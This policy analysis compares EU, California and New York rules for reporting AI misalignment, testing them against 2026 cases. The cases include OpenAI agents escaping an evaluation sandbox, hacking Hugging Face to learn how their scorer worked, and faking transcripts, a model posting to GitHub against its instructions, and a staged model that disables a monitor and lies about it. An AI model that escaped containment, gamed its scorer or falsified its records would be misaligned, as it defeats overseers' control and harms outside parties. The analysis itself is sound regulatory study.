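Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act requires external testing of very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code sets out the details and exceptions, so a company that has not signed it might dispute how far the requirement applies.

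### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 comes closer to a duty to act than anything else in the three sets of rules. A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". Because the measure covers development and use as well as release, the engineers in the example might have to stop using the model to program.

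The company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, its safety framework must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities.

That option matters for misalignment. A company might define its critical tier as the ability to carry out a long and complex task without its monitors noticing. The log-deleting model might tamper with its logs every day and still fall below that tier because it is far too clumsy to complete such a task unnoticed. Another model might reach the tier without ever having hidden anything.

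Samwald and colleagues partly closed this gap. In its decision, the company must take into account everything it learned while identifying and analysing the risks, so it can't ignore the log deletions just because they don't appear in its tiers. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including the possibility that a model's safeguards will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The model in the example has already subverted one, so the company should allow a wider margin or have a convincing reason not to.

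The company also judges whether the model meets its threshold. The Code tries to keep this decision from resting only with people who want to launch. A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by making an executive such as the head of research or product responsible for managing the risk, having a board committee oversee the process, and having a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitor it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identified Measure 8.1 as the part of this commitment most in need of clarification and supplied a detailed checklist. But all these executives and directors belong to the same company. Its framework must state whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision, but it can state that they have none.

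In the example, the company might move the logs to a system that the model cannot alter, rerun its tests, rate the remaining risk as low and launch on schedule. That could be a sensible response, but the Code would require the company to give the regulator its reasons.

The AI Office does not approve models before release. It may see a signatory's acceptance criteria shortly before a first launch, because the company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before launch and share it with the office within five working days of finalising it. But the Model Report, which contains the justification for releasing a particular model, can arrive on launch day. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

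If the AI Office disagrees, it can object that the company's threshold is too lenient, even if the company followed its own rules, because the Code requires "appropriate" criteria and a "state-of-the-art" framework. Cal OES has no comparable basis for objecting under SB 53. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also impose fines and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, order recalls.

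Measure 4.2 creates a duty to act, but that duty depends heavily on the company's own view of what is acceptable. An official who disagrees with that view will usually do so after customers already have the model, and will have to base any formal action on the Act. The outcome would probably depend on technical evidence about how dangerous a tendency is, which the company knows most about.

### The Model Report

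Under Measure 7.2, the company's Model Report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which this justification would fail, and an account of how the company made its decision. The company must also say whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

The Code requires much more evidence for the justification than the state laws do. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a particular record of the model's actions materially helps to explain a risk, the report must include that too. Random sampling makes it harder for a company to show officials only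 the model's best behaviour, although five samples would probably miss misbehaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

The log deletions happened during ordinary work, so they are not strictly an evaluation result, but the company would still find it hard to leave them out. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's propensities and how the company has used the model, and Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the systemic risks and the reasoning behind its estimates. That reasoning would be incomplete if it omitted a known case of the model evading oversight. However, the description of propensities can be "high-level", so a company might reduce the episode to a sentence about occasional problems with file handling.

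The report must also describe the safeguards the company has used and the limitations of each. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's outputs, retraining it or limiting who has access. Samwald and colleagues gave the example that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make later ones harder to detect. If the company used training to stop the log deletions, it should therefore tell the AI Office that the model may have learned to hide them better.

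Developers include reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report when the reports are available and confidentiality agreements allow it. The evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, with only the redactions that national security law requires.

A signatory must update the report if it has good reason to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. A change in the model's propensities or a near miss could do this. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must also generally update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

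As in California, the rules require little disclosure about a model that is shelved. The Model Report is due when the model reaches the market, so a company that abandons the log-deleting model does not have to write one. The company might reassess its framework because of the finding, and the AI Office would receive any new version with a log of what changed and why, but that log need not describe the abandoned model in any detail.

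### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
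- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to these outcomes and gives each type a deadline in Measure 9.3.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by the model itself or an intruder | 5 days |
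| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must also report, without waiting for proof, if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the event. While an incident is unresolved, the company must provide an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's deadline is the same as the Code's longest one, but California requires only a "short and plain" description, which is much shorter than the Code's final report.

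The company files these reports on a template the Commission has published, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has given less help with defining a serious incident. Its draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, and does not address the duty in Article 55, according to the law firm Freshfields.

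In most cases, a company has to report an incident only after something has gone wrong. Every outcome listed in Measure 9.3 is something the model's involvement "led to", and near misses are not listed. A company must consider near misses in its own risk assessment and include any relevant pattern of them in its report on a serious incident, but it does not have to report one separately. However, a cybersecurity breach can count as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. If a model copied its own weights out of secure storage, a signatory would have five days to report it, whereas California's categories for weight theft and loss of control both require death or injury.

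The log-deleting episode probably falls outside the European definition of a reportable incident. The model ran forbidden commands on the company's own systems, which could count as some kind of breach, but it caused no damage and took nothing. California's deception category might apply if the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, in which case state law could require a report that the European rules do not.

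### Reporting "if we're lucky"

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, thinks that even the apparent coverage of cyberattacks is fragile. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky* uses the break-in at Hugging Face as its test case. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the AI Office, but LawAI argues that the duty to do so depended on a generous reading of the law and lucky timing.

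The first weakness is the Act's definition of a serious incident. Legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the four outcomes the Act lists, only serious harm to property could plausibly describe the hack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act would not have required a report of the hack.

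The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and their reference to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" could cover only attacks on the model, not attacks by it. LawAI favours the broader interpretation because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which the model itself causes the breach by copying its own weights.

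For signatories, the Code supports LawAI's interpretation more firmly than the guidelines do. Measure 9.3 expressly includes cyberattacks and applies when the involvement of a company's model "directly or indirectly" led to one. But under the Code's glossary, the definitions in Article 3 of the Act prevail over any competing interpretation of terms used in the chapter, including "serious incident." A reluctant company could therefore argue that the Code's deadline for cyberattacks applies only if the attack also caused one of the four outcomes in the Act. This argument is probably the weaker one, because the cyberattack deadline would then add very little, and the drafters called for the Code to be interpreted in light of its purpose. No court has ruled on the question.

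OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face attack may have depended on when it released one of the models involved. Broadly, the Act applies to models on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether it also applies to models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for the duty to report, which then extended to the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have owed no report.

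The Code is again broader than the Act. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the recitals includes development before a model reaches the market. This coverage is more useful for a model headed for release than for one the company never means to sell, because the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope.

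A Commission official said it will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which quoted the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expected this interpretation to lead to legal disputes. If courts accept it, an internal model that attacks a European company could trigger the duty without a released model alongside it. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already contest the Act's reach, so courts may not accept it.

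One episode supports LawAI's concern about underreporting. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The episode shows that an event of this kind could go without a formal report after the duty had begun to apply, though OpenAI may have had some reason other than a narrow reading of the law for not filing one.

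LawAI recommends clearer definitions, coverage of internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, and better treatment for companies that report everything. It also recommends including near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk among reportable incidents. This last change would make the most difference for misalignment found before release. The other proposals mostly concern models that have already reached computers outside the company, so under those alone, a company that catches the problem internally would still have no incident to report.

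### What the public can see

The public sees very little of what developers report under the Code. Model Reports and incident reports go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. According to LawAI, Article 78(5) allows European regulators to share some information with their American counterparts.

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The measure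 sets no publication date, so a summary could appear after launch.

The AI Office might receive records of what the log-deleting model did, the company's estimate of the risk and the outside evaluators' findings. The public might read that the company had assessed loss of control and found the risk acceptable. California would also require the company to publish a transparency report.

Outside evaluators could tell the public more. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released models, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible disclosure. A company can normally make evaluators wait no more than 30 working days to publish their findings. Because evaluators get this access only once a model is on the market, they may find a tendency that the company missed or did not disclose, but too late to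 affect the original release decision.

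## Findings from 2026 tested against the rules

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed three findings about its own models. They test the rules better than invented examples can, because nobody arranged the facts to fit the definitions. SB 53 applied to all three. The RAISE Act did not yet apply, but treating it as already in force shows what it would have required. OpenAI had signed the EU Code, and its European duty to report serious incidents already applied. A fourth case, which is invented, covers deception that appears only in a test built to elicit it.

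### How the break-in at Hugging Face unfolded

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use one specified flaw to break into test software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It meant to isolate the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) from the internet and from one another. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

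| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its evaluations, and agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
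| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under evaluation |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |

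Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later reconstructed what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat the program that scored them and hoped to find clues about that program at Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment.

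About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the episode was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The episode is an awkward example of a finding made before release because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, and it released the other one while the incident was under way.

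### Whether California's definition covered it

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the break-in against each part of the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories did not apply because they require either actual harm on a larger scale than the break-in caused or an injury, and nobody was injured. The remaining category covers deception, and they divided it into three elements.

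They thought OpenAI's agents might have used deceptive techniques against the company, since the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. But the agents might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

The August investigation supplied some of the missing evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 agent transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, contained faked records. In the most advanced version, an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. These findings make the deception element much easier to argue, but OpenAI could still point out that the fakes found were small tests of the technique and that, in the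 cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer and did not mention fooling people. However, the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and false entries in a transcript can mislead anyone who reads it.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in was arguably reportable despite the exclusion for evaluations. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking against set targets in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not designed or contemplated an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because the exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deception of the developer.

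They found that the hardest element to satisfy was the last, a demonstration of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' ability to hack without supervision made more serious consequences possible, but so do most improvements in AI capability. The break-in injured no one and caused limited financial harm, far less than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

A critic could answer that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" in August and said that current model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents. If the company that knows most about the event sees it that way, the event seems to demonstrate something about catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether it demonstrates a material increase in that risk, because the agents may only have revealed a danger that already existed, and the statute sets no baseline for measuring an increase.

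The deceiving model must also be a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, a condition that Arnold and Llerena did not examine. LawAI points out that public data do not confirm whether the internal model passed that threshold. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that both models fall on the same side of the threshold, but a company can train models of similar size with different amounts of computation.

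California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. Pho reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow was speaking on 10 August at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees, which CalMatters transcribes in *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A spokesperson for the agency later defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

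The spokesperson has a point about ordinary incidents. An office that watches for catastrophic AI risk has little reason to hear that criminals stole an AI company's payroll records. But the agency's defense doesn't account for the fact that the attackers in this case were the company's own models, which had got past the controls meant to contain them.

Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so there was no public evidence yet of faked transcripts, though his office may have known more than the public did. An official's remark at a hearing does not bind a court, and the facts now support a stronger case for reporting than they did in July. Whether a report was required is arguable, and the state's own agency sides with the view that it was not. New York copied the definition, so the same analysis applies there, though its office could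 take a different view.

The other state channels add little. OpenAI never deployed the internal model, so it did not have to publish a transparency report for it. The report for GPT-5.6 Sol was due by 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The confidential summary of internal-use risk is more likely to apply, though it is unclear whether an evaluation counts as "internal use". LawAI observes that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing internal-use risks less thoroughly.

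### When a report would have been due, and what it would have contained

If the rules covered the break-in, OpenAI's reporting deadlines depended on when it discovered the incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, a report to Cal OES would have been due by 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, and the EU Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have been 25 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, so it had enough information to meet all three deadlines.

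But the 15 days arguably started earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. OpenAI conceded that some of those signs should have triggered an earlier response. If the team that noticed the agents in late May had thereby "discovered" a critical safety incident, the 15 days ended around mid-June, weeks before the attack.

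OpenAI would probably answer that the company as a whole did not yet understand the evidence it had. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's discovery. What the team saw in May was also less alarming than what followed, so it would have been harder to fit into the definition. A report at that stage could have prompted questions before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed, but the law's high threshold made one very unlikely.

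The contents of a disclosure matter as much as its date. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. This correction matters because agents that study how to fool their scorer are a different problem from agents that look up answers. OpenAI also first described its internal model as "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release it. That affects whether European law applies to the model.

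A report written to California's deadline might have contained both early descriptions. The state requires only a short account, and LawAI notes that a developer may amend it but does not have to. The EU Code is much better suited to changing facts because it requires regular updates and a final report.

Arnold and Llerena listed the questions they thought a useful report should answer: how hard the isolated environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, whether similar incidents had happened earlier, how quickly OpenAI warned the affected companies, and how it planned to resume testing. California's list of required contents covers none of this. OpenAI and the outside investigators provided much of this information in August without a state order.

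Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI disclosed its role, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, staying silent would have left a victim and the police searching for an attacker that OpenAI could identify. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if nobody else had noticed. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, so some American officials apparently knew about the attack even though OpenAI had no clear duty to file with Cal OES.

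### What OpenAI reported in Europe

OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office, and it probably had to under the generous reading of the AI Act that LawAI defends. LawAI does not give the date of the disclosure, so its account does not show whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

OpenAI could not have avoided the duty by arguing that it was only running a test with reduced safeguards. LawAI notes that the Act requires adversarial testing and that the Code calls for results that reflect a model's full abilities. Arguably, a model intended for the European market must also comply from the start of its development, with enforcement beginning only at launch. That argument would apply to a model that a company plans to sell, but OpenAI's internal model was never intended for sale.

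The threshold for a "serious" cyberattack is less clear. LawAI suggests several signs that this one qualified, including the number of agents, how they got around the barriers between them and the internet, and the faked transcripts. These factors are sensible, but neither the Act nor the Code lists them as a test.

OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry in May, but it did file one about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers had found the hijacking, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. LawAI reports that OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The incidents differed in severity, so treating them differently does not prove that OpenAI was inconsistent.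 But a regulator that depends on these reports would struggle to predict from the text of the rules alone which ones it will receive.

The break-in may also have required OpenAI to revise its Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's role in attacking another company could undermine the report's reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that the episode was a warning about two of the four systemic risks the Commission has identified, presumably loss of control and cyber offense.

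OpenAI could fairly reply that Sol's customers were using it under conditions very different from those in the evaluation. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A revised report could reasonably include that result and keep the original conclusion, but the AI Office would want to see the reasoning. Whether OpenAI sent such a revision is confidential.

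### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

No rule required the outside investigation, so OpenAI and the investigators negotiated its terms. On 29 July, they agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehavior. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations.

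The access was substantial for a voluntary arrangement. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. The first set of about 285 transcripts was too narrow, and OpenAI later invited them back and supplied a much larger set. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

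The investigators could not run the internal model, which OpenAI told them was unavailable even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each dataset. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had joined the attack, and the investigators acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

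The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages that agents had exchanged during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security damage, or how well the company had investigated the incident and planned its response. The scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how the behavior had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR regards questions like these as part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

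OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than a hundred. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their judgments while drafting. This unusually frank disclosure shows that depending on an invitation can influence what investigators write.

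The agreed scope of the investigation excluded OpenAI's handling of the early warnings, which matters legally because California's deadline depends on when the company discovered the incident. The investigation did produce the best evidence on whether the agents had used deception, one element of the state's definition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question. The public's main source on that question is OpenAI's own report.

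### The model that posted to GitHub

On 20 July, a day before it announced its part in the break-in, OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident. It had been using a new model internally for long tasks with little supervision. The model left its isolated environment and, against its instructions, posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model, according to KQED.

The exclusion for evaluations does not apply here, because the misbehavior arose in ordinary use. But the behavior must also be "deceptive", and a model that publishes something on a public website has disobeyed its developer without obviously deceiving it. If the model had also hidden how it got out, that might count as deception, but the company would still have to find a material increase in catastrophic risk. On the public facts, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act required an incident report.

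The internal-use summary fits much better. Large developers must already describe in their frameworks how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI assessed this episode as part of that risk, it had to include the assessment in its next quarterly summary to Cal OES, but it had nothing to include if it treated the post as a configuration error and never assessed the catastrophic risk. In New York, under the current guidance, the deadline would have been 30 July for a second-quarter assessment or 30 October for a third-quarter one.

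Under EU rules, the post does not appear to be a serious incident, because it hurt nobody and, as far as the public knows, did not involve breaking into anyone else's system. OpenAI could also argue that the reporting duty did not apply, since the model was not yet on the market. But if OpenAI later releases the model in the EU, its Model Report must cover the model's tendencies and how the company has used the model. Ignoring instructions and leaving an isolated environment clearly shows a tendency relevant to loss of control, even if the company has since corrected it.

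OpenAI's disclosure of the unauthorized post is better evidence of voluntary openness than its disclosure of the break-in, because no victim had raised an alarm. Somebody could have noticed the post, so the company was under some outside pressure, but it had no clear duty to tell the public. OpenAI later asked for SB 53 to cover conduct during training or evaluation that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That amendment would not obviously have created a duty to disclose the post, because an unauthorized post on a public website does neither.

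### Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a person or an automated system was less able to detect misbehavior by reading what the model writes down while it works. A model can become harder to monitor without misbehaving, because it may write less reasoning or reasoning that is a poorer guide to what it will do.

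The finding matters because OpenAI relies heavily and increasingly on monitoring its models' written reasoning, which works less well if Astra's reasoning reveals less. After studying the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol learn or work with software tools. For models in Astra's class, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

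The finding does not resemble a critical safety incident, because there was no event and nobody had shown that Astra deceived its developer. The relevant document in California and New York is the transparency report. The law required OpenAI to summarize the result there if it assessed monitorability as part of the catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, but OpenAI could have left the finding out if its researchers studied monitorability separately.

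OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company failed to do so with its Astra releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A reader would expect the loss-of-control assessment to explain how much the weaker monitoring matters and what OpenAI did to compensate. If the complaint is right, the public received the finding without the company's full account of its significance. The complaint remains an allegation, and whether it is right depends on exactly what OpenAI promised.

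The EU Code is clearer because it requires a Model Report to describe each safeguard and its limitations. A signatory that relies on monitoring written reasoning therefore has to disclose that the monitoring has become less reliable, even if it can show that the model has never misbehaved. But the report is confidential, so the Code would let OpenAI publish less than it did.

### Deception seen only in a staged test

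In the constructed case, a large developer's safety team builds a scenario in which a monitor keeps a model from reaching its goal. In 3% of runs, the model disables the monitor and tells the team that the monitor crashed. The company finds this three weeks before launch, but sees nothing similar in months of internal use.

Neither state requires an incident report, because the company designed the evaluation to elicit this behavior. This is true even if the whole team concludes from the result that the model is dangerous. The company has to mention the finding in its transparency report only if the test was part of its catastrophic-risk assessment.

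A company could also avoid the finding by not running the test, and Arnold and Llerena warn about the incentive to do so. The exclusion removes that incentive as far as incident reports are concerned, because the company never has to file a staged result, but it also means the state doesn't receive those results.

Some real tests are harder to classify. KQED describes a test in which a researcher asked an early form of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from its isolated environment and then get in touch. Mythos did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had designed the test to elicit an escape but had not asked for wider internet access. The exclusion covers everything the model did if "this behavior" is read broadly. Under a narrow reading, it covers only what the researcher requested, and the company would have to consider whether the extra steps involved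 deception and materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU Code handles the constructed case in almost the opposite way. No serious incident has occurred, so the company files no incident report. But the result is relevant to loss of control, so the company must include the 3% rate in the Model Report and explain how it ran the test. The five random samples that the Code requires would add little. At a 3% rate, the chance that any of the five shows the deception is only about 14%, so officials would learn more from the reported rate. They can also ask for more samples.

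The company would also have to explain why it still considered the risk acceptable. The state laws would let it launch on schedule without explaining the result to anyone, unless its own framework required an explanation.

### The four cases side by side

The table separates incident reports from the documents a company prepares on a schedule or at release. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on a disputed or uncertain reading of the legal text. "Arguable" without an asterisk means the text is reasonably clear but the answer depends on what the company chose to assess.

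| Case and document | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as if in force | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: incident report | Arguable* | Arguable* | Required* |
| Hugging Face: internal-use summary, or revised Model Report for Sol | Arguable* | Arguable* | Arguable* |
| GitHub post: incident report | Not required* | Not required* | Not required* |
| GitHub post: internal-use summary, or Model Report | Arguable | Arguable | Required if OpenAI releases the model in the EU |
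| Astra's monitorability: incident report | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Astra's monitorability: transparency report, or Model Report | Arguable | Arguable | Required |
| Staged deception: incident report | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Staged deception: transparency report, or Model Report | Arguable | Arguable | Required |

Neither state column has a plain "required" for any finding. A developer could stay silent about each of these findings and have at least a reasonable argument that it had broken no state reporting duty, unless it had promised more in its framework. New York's shorter deadline doesn't change whether a report is required. For misalignment found before release, the state laws therefore require a company to disclose little beyond what it has already chosen to assess under its own framework.

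The EU Code adds considerably more, mainly through the Model Report, which covers a tendency, a weakened safeguard or a test result even if no harm has occurred. The duty to report incidents covers only the break-in, and only on a generous reading of the AI Act. Every "required" in the European column refers to a confidential filing with the AI Office, so a company could comply fully while the public learned very little.

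Most of what the public knows about the three real cases comes from disclosures that no state law clearly required. The three are also a poor sample of what companies find, because they include only cases that somebody disclosed. KQED asked how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, a question no official could answer.

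## Published safety documents before and after the rules

California's legislature called for standardized reporting but did not specify whether developers only had to cover the same subjects or also had to report comparable evidence on each one. Comparable evidence is needed to determine how often a model deceived its developer before release. The documents that companies have published since 2025 have become more alike in the subjects they cover, but there is much less sign that their evidence has become more comparable.

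### Disclosure in 2025

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed baseline in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored the flagship models of 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data to how a company enforces its usage rules. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public material. All 13 could contest their scores.

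The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall reflects a different set of companies and a harder test, which kept only nine indicators unchanged. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. These indicators cover many kinds of risk, including explicit content, so a company could earn the points without testing for deception.

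The eight companies that had signed the EU Code (including xAI, which signed only part of it) averaged 11.2 points more than the five that had not. Most of the difference came from "downstream" disclosures, which cover how people use a model and how the company polices that use. Even so, Wan and colleagues believed that the policy "currently has minimal impact" on transparency.

The timing supports them, because companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the Code was finished and before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies also chose whether to sign, so those that signed may already have been more open. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own reports for the Index, compared with two of the five non-signatories. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not.

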